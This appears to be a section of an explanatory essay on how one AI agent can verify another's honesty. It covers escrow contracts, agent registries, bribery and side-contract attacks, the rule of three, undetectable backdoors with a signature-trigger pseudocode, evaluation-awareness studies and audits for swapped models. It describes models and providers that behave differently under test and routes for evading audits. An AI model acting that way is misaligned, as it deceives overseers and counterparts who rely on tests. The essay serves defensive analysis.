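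Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let newer models write their own terms. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, each needing chips that the other may hold. Promises to pay for a partner's later moves aren't binding, but the agents can negotiate a contract before play. In one version, a model turns their agreement into structured data that the game enforces, and an agent that can't pay what it owes scores zero. In another, a judge model rereads the negotiation at each move and decides whether the deal covers that move. Agents cooperated more with contracts than with ordinary trading. The game's own software enforced the terms, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents can check contracts.

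Recourse comes closer to B's situation because its contracts run on a public test network, although no real money is at stake. In a simulated database, it left half as much uncompensated harm as permission checks and local recovery alone. An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rule did exactly as well. The blockchain's advantage is that no company can keep the money or block a dispute, which matters only if A and B have no company they both trust. An undisputed claim cost $278, or 28% of the $1,000 maximum payout, at one assumed gas price, but would cost about six cents at the price measured on the test network.

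Registries of agents have grown much faster than escrow systems for them. ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from clients and one for independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

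| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of a feedback entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the registries, B would most need the one for independent checks, which could record TEE attestations or re-executions backed by a deposit. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on these blockchains.

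A registry entry also doesn't establish who is behind an agent. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell along with its record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) therefore distinguishes the *protocol identity* that ERC-8004 provides from an *economic identity*, which the standard does not provide. To be useful to B, an entry would have to be tied to the operator, the software version and the wallet's authority, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends. Even then, B would have to verify the link between the entry and the running program.

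### Deals that humans offer to an AI system

A smart contract could also back a promise that humans make to an AI. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers who suspect a model of having unintended goals should offer it something it wants, such as a donation to a cause of its choice, in exchange for revealing those goals or doing useful work despite them. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that nobody can sue an agent in court. An agent can't sue anyone either, so the model would have no remedy if the developers broke their promise. A smart contract could hold the money and pay it out on stated conditions, and the model could read the code.

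The biggest difficulty is that the model sees only what its developers show it. B can keep its own copy of the ledger, but a developer could invent an entire blockchain. Developers routinely test models on fictional scenarios, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is one of them. A blockchain like Bitcoin offers some protection because each block takes a great deal of computing to make, and so would a convincing fake. But the model would need to know how much computing to expect, and it would probably check the blocks with tools that the developer runs.

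The condition for payment is also a problem, because the ledger doesn't show whether the model told the truth about its goals. If the developer decides, the contract gives the model no more assurance than the developer's word. An independent panel could decide instead, or the contract could pay on a fixed date unless the panel finds that the model lied, which puts the burden of proof on the humans. Either way, the model has to trust a panel it may know only from the developer's description.

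Humans also have objections. If the model controls the money, a badly motivated model gets funds that nobody can recover. Paying a named charity instead avoids this, and the model doesn't need a key that its developer could read in the logs. But this only works if the model cares about the charity. The humans also can't easily verify that the model has kept its side of the deal.

Locking up the money is the easiest part of such a deal and the only part a contract handles well. An outside trustee and a public record of kept promises seem more useful, though a model would have to learn about those through its developers too. A contract could still help by preventing developers from backing out once the model has done its part.

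### A second contract that changes the incentives

B may still mispredict A after checking a contract completely, because A's operator can sign another one. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats deploying a contract as a move in the game. A game is a tree of possible choices, and a contract removes some of its owner's branches in advance. A player can make a threat credible by removing its own sensible options, without changing the original game's rules. In Kockesen's example, an incumbent firm does this by signing a contract with a third party.

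Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, applied this model to two escrow contracts for trade. In one, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes the hash of a digital item, and both parties put down deposits. If the buyer disputes delivery, the contract checks the delivered item's hash against the published one. The contract appears to punish every form of cheating, but the seller can deploy a *side contract* that acts on its behalf in the main one and sends the correct item only if the buyer has committed to disputing delivery.

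Suppose that the price is 100, the item is worth 130 to the buyer, and the deposit is 20. Here is what the buyer ends up with:

| What happens | Buyer's result |
| --- | --- |
| No side contract, honest trade | 130 − 100 = 30 |
| Buyer obeys and disputes falsely | 130 − 100 − 20 = 10 |
| Buyer refuses and gets a refund | 0 |

The buyer does best by obeying and losing its deposit. The seller gets its money either way, so the attack assumes that a player prefers to harm the other when it loses nothing by doing so. The attack also requires the buyer to be able to bind itself with a contract. Schwartzbach's contract resists the attack, partly because its arbitrator sometimes makes mistakes. The seller might lose a false dispute, so it no longer wants one.

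*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) argues that developers normally analyse a contract as if the players had no other contracts, and so can declare an unsafe contract secure. For two players who can see all earlier moves, a simple algorithm detects the problem, and B could run it on its deal with A. With more players and contracts, the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

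These models assume that everyone can see every contract, and a threat does need an audience. A bribe doesn't. Suppose that C, a competitor of B, deploys a contract that pays A's operator 3 if A cheats B. A's declared program and its deposit contract stay exactly as B checked them, but the gain from cheating rises from 2 to 5. For a bribe of size s, the smallest sufficient deposit becomes

```
D ≥ (2 + s) / q
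```

At q = 10%, that is 50 instead of 20. If A has deposited exactly 20, even the smallest bribe is enough to change the outcome.

Prototypes of such contracts already exist. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three that pay Ethereum's validators to misbehave. Their terms and amounts are public, so a careful counterpart could find them. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built a version that hides them. Like the encumbered wallet, it can buy votes in online organisations, and it uses TEEs to conceal who takes part. They called it a realistic future threat but not a current one, because a few large holders already dominated most of these organisations.

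B can't search for a hidden contract, so it should ask for a deposit well above the minimum, especially if a third party would profit from a breach. When the smart contract makes the payment, a bribe to A's operator can't release or divert money that is already locked. The briber would have to corrupt the oracle or the arbitrator, and their deposits need the same margin.

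## What repeated observation can and cannot show

The size of A's deposit depended on q, the chance that a breach costs A the money. B might hope to learn q from A's past behaviour, or to learn directly whether A is honest. Suppose A has paid B in all 300 of their past dealings. B gathered this evidence without any source code, special chip or help from A's operator.

### What 300 clean rounds establish

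Suppose A departs from its declared program in a share d of rounds, at random. The chance of n clean rounds is then (1 − d)^n. B can ask how large d could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely:

```
(1 − d)^n = 0.05
d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, so it applies to the 95% level. For 99%, B would use 4.6. At the 95% level, the bound after 300 clean rounds is 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and call it the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

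The probability that d is below 1% also depends on what B believed beforehand, so the bound doesn't imply that this probability is 95%. Bayes' rule applies as in the reliance calculation, with (1 − d)^300 as the chance f that a false declaration passes.

| How often a dishonest A deviates | Chance of 300 clean rounds | B's p afterwards, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 round in 100 | 5% | 95% |
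| 1 round in 1,000 | 74% | 57% |
| 1 round in 10,000 | 97% | 51% |

If A uses a second decision path once in 10,000 rounds, B therefore has only a 3% chance of seeing it in the 300 rounds and would need about 30,000 rounds for a 95% chance.

The calculation also assumes that B notices every deviation. If B notices each one with probability q, the bound becomes 3/(nq). For a missing payment, q is close to 1. But if A has promised not to buy from a certain supplier and B would hear of only one purchase in ten, the bound on the deviation rate is still 10% after 300 rounds with no observed deviation.

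B can't learn q from a clean record, because the record looks the same whether A kept its promise or B missed the breaches. B can measure q by planting breaches. For example, B asks a friendly company to break a similar promise 20 times and counts how many breaches its monitoring catches. If it catches all 20, the same formula gives a q above 86%. This bound applies only to breaches like the planted ones, and A's operator will look for a kind that is harder to notice.

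### Rounds that are not alike

The rule of three applies only if d is the same in every round. Suppose A's program contains the concealed branch from earlier, which defects on payments above 10,000. If all 300 payments were smaller, the branch never ran, and another 30,000 small payments wouldn't have triggered it either.

B should therefore count only the rounds that resemble the next one. If 12 of the 300 payments were above 10,000, the exact formula gives a bound of 22% for large payments. If none were, the record gives no bound for them. The count should also restart when A's operator installs a new version, because the old rounds tested a different program.

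A dishonest operator has a reason to make some rounds much larger than others. Three hundred honest payments of 10 are worth making if they persuade B to accept one deal worth 10,000, on which the operator can then cheat. B can split the large deal into many equal parts, so that the record covers deals of the same size and B risks only one part at a time.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a famous case of rounds that differed. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard on the road. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the inputs the software used: steering wheel position,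 speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. These inputs tracked the official test procedure exactly.

Yacobucci (2015), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, put the number of affected cars at nearly half a million. Each could have passed the laboratory test a hundred more times. In 2014, West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation instead analysed emissions in actual use, and their results led the regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

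B can copy that approach by dealing with A through accounts that A doesn't know, at unannounced times, for amounts in the range of its real deals. B can also check what inputs A's program receives, because software can treat a test differently only if some input differs. CliqueBot receives only one text, so a trial with B's real text gives it the same input as a real round. A wrapper that also reads the clock, the amount and the counterpart's name could use any of these to tell a trial from a real round. Anyone who reads the wrapper's source can see whether it does, but a learned policy has no source that would show this.

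### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train one. A dishonest company can put a *backdoor* in the classifier and keep a secret key to it. Anyone with the key can flip the decision on any application by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the loan amount.

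Their first construction uses digital signatures. It reads every input as a message m followed by a few unimportant digits z:

```
if z is a valid signature of m:
    return whatever the attacker wants
else:
    return the honest classifier's answer
```

To find an input on which this classifier differs from the honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, provided that *one-way functions* (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If B tested the classifier on a billion randomly chosen inputs and found no difference, the rule of three would correctly bound the rate of differences on such inputs at 3 in a billion. The bound does not cover inputs that the operator constructs with the key.

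Someone reading this classifier's code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't trigger it. The second construction stays hidden even from a checker who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output. The attacker draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a faint periodic pattern in a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips every hidden unit, which flips the answer.

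| | Signature backdoor | Random-weights backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to | any classifier | two types of network with one hidden layer |
| The checker may | query the classifier | read all weights and training data |
| Proof assumes | one-way functions exist | certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Weakness for the attacker | the code may reveal the check | one triggered input exposes the secret |

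In both cases, "undetectable" means that no checker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing. The theorems don't imply that backdoors are common, or that a careless attacker would escape detection. The stronger theorem also doesn't cover a large language model, whose weights all change over a long training run. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, but they show that the signature backdoor can.

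The result matters to B if A's wrapper checks B's invoice with a model that A's operator trained. B writes the invoice, but A could still get the trigger into it, because customers often supply an order reference for the supplier to print, and a long reference has room for a signature. With the right reference, the model would reject a correct invoice. B can insist that the wrapper remove any text A supplied before the model sees the invoice.

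Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest defences that don't require finding the backdoor. One is to average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input, which neutralizes any trigger smaller than the alterations. They recommend caution with this defence because an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger. Another defence is to verify the whole training run, but the client must then control the random numbers too, because the second construction requires tampering only with those.

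### Models that recognise a test

Language models appear to acquire from training something like the test detection that Volkswagen's engineers had to write themselves. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the researchers asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the main purpose of the exchange was to get something useful or to assess the model. They used a fifth of the data to choose the best questions for each model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

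The reported AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest in its family.

| Family | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
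| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The model in the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in these scores, and every model rated real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this effect, but the scores above are uncorrected.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested also gives an upper bound on how often it recognises tests unprompted. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, but one that can may never consider the question during ordinary work. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often models consider it unprompted. A model's written reasoning gives a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to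 a third of runs in some evaluations, and Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers can also examine the activations inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the activations of six models, and the best detector for each model separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues review work by several groups that altered the activations linked to recognizing tests, which changed how safely the models behaved. So in at least some models, recognizing a test affects what the model does.

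A can leave B with a misleading record even if it doesn't recognise every test. Suppose A's learned policy cheats in 1% of the rounds it takes to be real, and A recognises 90% of tests but mistakes 30% of real rounds for tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9. It then cheats in 0.1% of tests and 0.7% of real rounds. The chance of seeing no cheating is 74% over 300 tests and 12% over 300 real rounds. These studies show that the ability such a policy needs already exists, but not that any commercial model follows one.

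### Which model an interface really serves

If A's wrapper calls a model on another company's computers, as TEE_HEE does, attesting the wrapper won't reveal whether the company has swapped the model. B can still send questions to the model and study the answers.

Providers have a motive to substitute a smaller model, because it costs less to run. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes resellers whose answers didn't match the model they advertised. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

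Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main ways to check from outside whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. One difficult case was quantization, in which the provider stores the same model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

- They trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. The classifiers distinguished quantized from original models about 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. Earlier work had reached about 98% for entirely different models.
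- They asked models to identify themselves. The models usually knew their family name, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or quantization were right, and a hidden instruction could make a model claim to be another one.
- They applied the test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares a batch of answers from the interface with a batch from a genuine copy. The test asks whether answers from different batches agree, token by token, as often as answers from the same batch. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, the same as for an honest provider.
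- They compared the probabilities that the interface reported for each token with those of a genuine copy. This was the most sensitive method, but many providers don't reveal the probabilities.

Cai and colleagues also describe how a provider can use Volkswagen's trick by recognising well-known test questions, sending them to the genuine model and sending everything else to the cheap one.

Later audits are much better at detecting partial substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm, run a genuine copy of the claimed model and calculate how surprising each answer is to it:

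```
z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise)
    / standard deviation
```

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gives it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its tokens. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the surprise of all answers together. The audit therefore first adjusts the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choices are, until the average z is about zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3, because a cheaper model produces some answers that remain surprising at any temperature. The audit raises an alarm if the count exceeds what 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would produce, for example 5 answers in 200.

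Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 honest interfaces for two open models, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then mixed in answers from substitutes. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught the mixture when the provider claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B and gave long answers.

| Actual model behind some of the answers | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
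| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same model, an older release of the advertised one, on two services. On the developer's platform, doubling the audit to 400 requests still left the detection rate at 7% or lower. In 99% of trials with long answers, the audit also flagged an interface that openly adds its own instructions to every conversation, so an alarm doesn't always mean fraud.

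An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, so B could run one every day. It needs the weights of the claimed model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) doesn't need the weights. It asks an interface for random numbers or strings, whose patterns differ from model to model, and also estimates the share of requests that go to the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) similarly compares answers to a fixed set of questions with those from trusted interfaces. A provider that learns the questions can route them to the genuine model, and it could do the same with requests for random strings, which few real users make.

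Test questions that look ordinary are harder for an agent to single out, but it may still recognize them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents an earlier test and notes that it hasn't been tried against a provider who knows the method and could reroute the prompts most likely to expose them.

All these audits look for a pattern across hundreds of answers, which suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider is cutting costs. But B cares about one answer, the verdict on its invoice, and a provider that uses a different model for that answer alone would pass every audit in the table. Rerunning the model exactly is the better check when the model is public and deterministic.

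### When future deals outweigh cheating

Observation can also change what A's operator wants to do. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and B stops cooperating for good once it notices A cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight A's operator puts on the next round relative to this one. If the only reason for discounting is that the relationship may end, δ = 0.9 means each round has a 10% chance of being the last.

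By cheating once, A gains T − R now. With probability q, B notices, and A then gets P instead of R in every later round. That loss is worth

```
(R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (R − P) δ / (1 − δ)
```

Cheating doesn't pay if the gain is at most q times the loss, so

```
q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P))
```

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the gain is 2 and the loss is 18, so q must be at least 0.11. An agent that cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next round, so cheating repeatedly doesn't increase its expected payoff either.

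| Weight on the next round | Smallest q that deters cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

B's monitoring can therefore be quite poor in a long relationship. B also doesn't need evidence that would convince an arbitrator, as it would to claim a deposit, because it can stop cooperating once it notices a violation.

The condition fails when the rounds are unequal. At δ = 0.9, future deals are worth 18 points to A in total, so A gains by cheating in any round that offers more than 18 extra, even if B is certain to notice. B then needs a deposit to cover the difference. A final round that both sides know about has the same problem, because A has no future deals to lose. A's operator will cheat in that round, B will expect it and defect too, and the round before it then becomes the last one that matters. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in every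 earlier round, so the parties should not fix a last round in advance.

The threat also assumes that A can't come back under another name. If the operator can register a new agent, and newcomers go through m rounds of mutual defection before anyone cooperates with them, the only penalty for being caught is those m rounds. At δ = 0.9, no q is high enough if m = 1, and q has to be at least 59% if m = 2, 27% if m = 5 and 17% if m = 10. The cheap identities in the ERC-8004 registries are therefore a problem for B unless newcomers pay something or wait a long time.

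False alarms also weaken the threat. If an honest payment appears to be missing once in 100 rounds and B never forgives, an honest A has less future cooperation to lose, and the smallest q rises from 11% to about 13%. More seriously, cooperation then lasts only about 100 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. If B forgives occasional failures, A's operator can pass off real cheating as accidents.

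### Reputations, and why they can wear out

A may meet each counterpart only once. Its record can still matter if every new counterpart sees what happened to the earlier ones.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player facing a series of opponents who each play once and observe all previous play. They assume that the opponents put some probability, however small, on the long-lived player being a type that always plays the pure strategy the long-lived player would most like to commit to. The long-lived player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from real commitment as the player becomes more patient.

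The reason is that opponents can doubt a consistent player only a limited number of times. Suppose A's operator decides in each round whether its declaration is genuine, and everyone learns the answer afterwards. Counterparts initially believe there is a 1% chance that the operator is a type that always declares honestly. In the running example, a counterpart refuses to rely on A only if it thinks the chance of a genuine declaration is 1/3 or less. If the declaration then turns out to be genuine, Bayes' rule at least triples the probability of the honest type:

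```
1% → 3% → 9% → 27% → 81%
```

After four such surprises the probability is above 1/3, and every later counterpart relies on A. An operator who always declares honestly therefore gets 1 in at most four rounds and 3 in every other round. Even if the four refusals come first, the operator's discounted average is at least 2.92 when δ = 0.99 and 2.31 when δ = 0.9.

This guarantee is for A, not B. The operator earns at least this much in equilibrium, but it may do so by imitating the honest type for a while and then cheating.

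The argument also holds only if counterparts see what A would have done. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the result changes when the players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same. If a counterpart who distrusts A declines, nobody learns whether A would have paid, and the probability stays at 1%. A can avoid this by publishing a signed and attested decision in every round, including rounds where the counterpart declines.

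The discussion so far has assumed an accurate record. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) considers opponents who see only a noisy public signal of what the player did. It finds that a player can't permanently keep a reputation for a strategy that wouldn't be an equilibrium if everyone knew the player's type. Always declaring honestly is such a strategy when each counterpart plays only once, because an operator whom the current counterpart trusts completely would rather get 5 from a false declaration than 3 from an honest one.

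As in Bagwell's game, counterparts who were almost certain of A's honesty would dismiss a bad signal as noise, so an ordinary operator could cheat occasionally with little damage to its reputation. But cheating makes bad signals more frequent, and over enough rounds the counterparts learn from that frequency whether the operator is the honest or the ordinary type. They could remain unsure forever only if the ordinary operator behaved exactly like the honest type, which it has no reason to do when cheating damages its reputation so little.

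This can take a long time. If 1% of honest payments appear to be missing and an operator cheats in another 0.5% of rounds, the counterparts need roughly 5,000 rounds to tell whether it is cheating, with a 5% chance of error either way. The result is about permanent reputations, so it doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine. An operator that discounts the future can profit from a reputation for years before losing it, and a counterpart that arrives in the meantime sees an excellent record.
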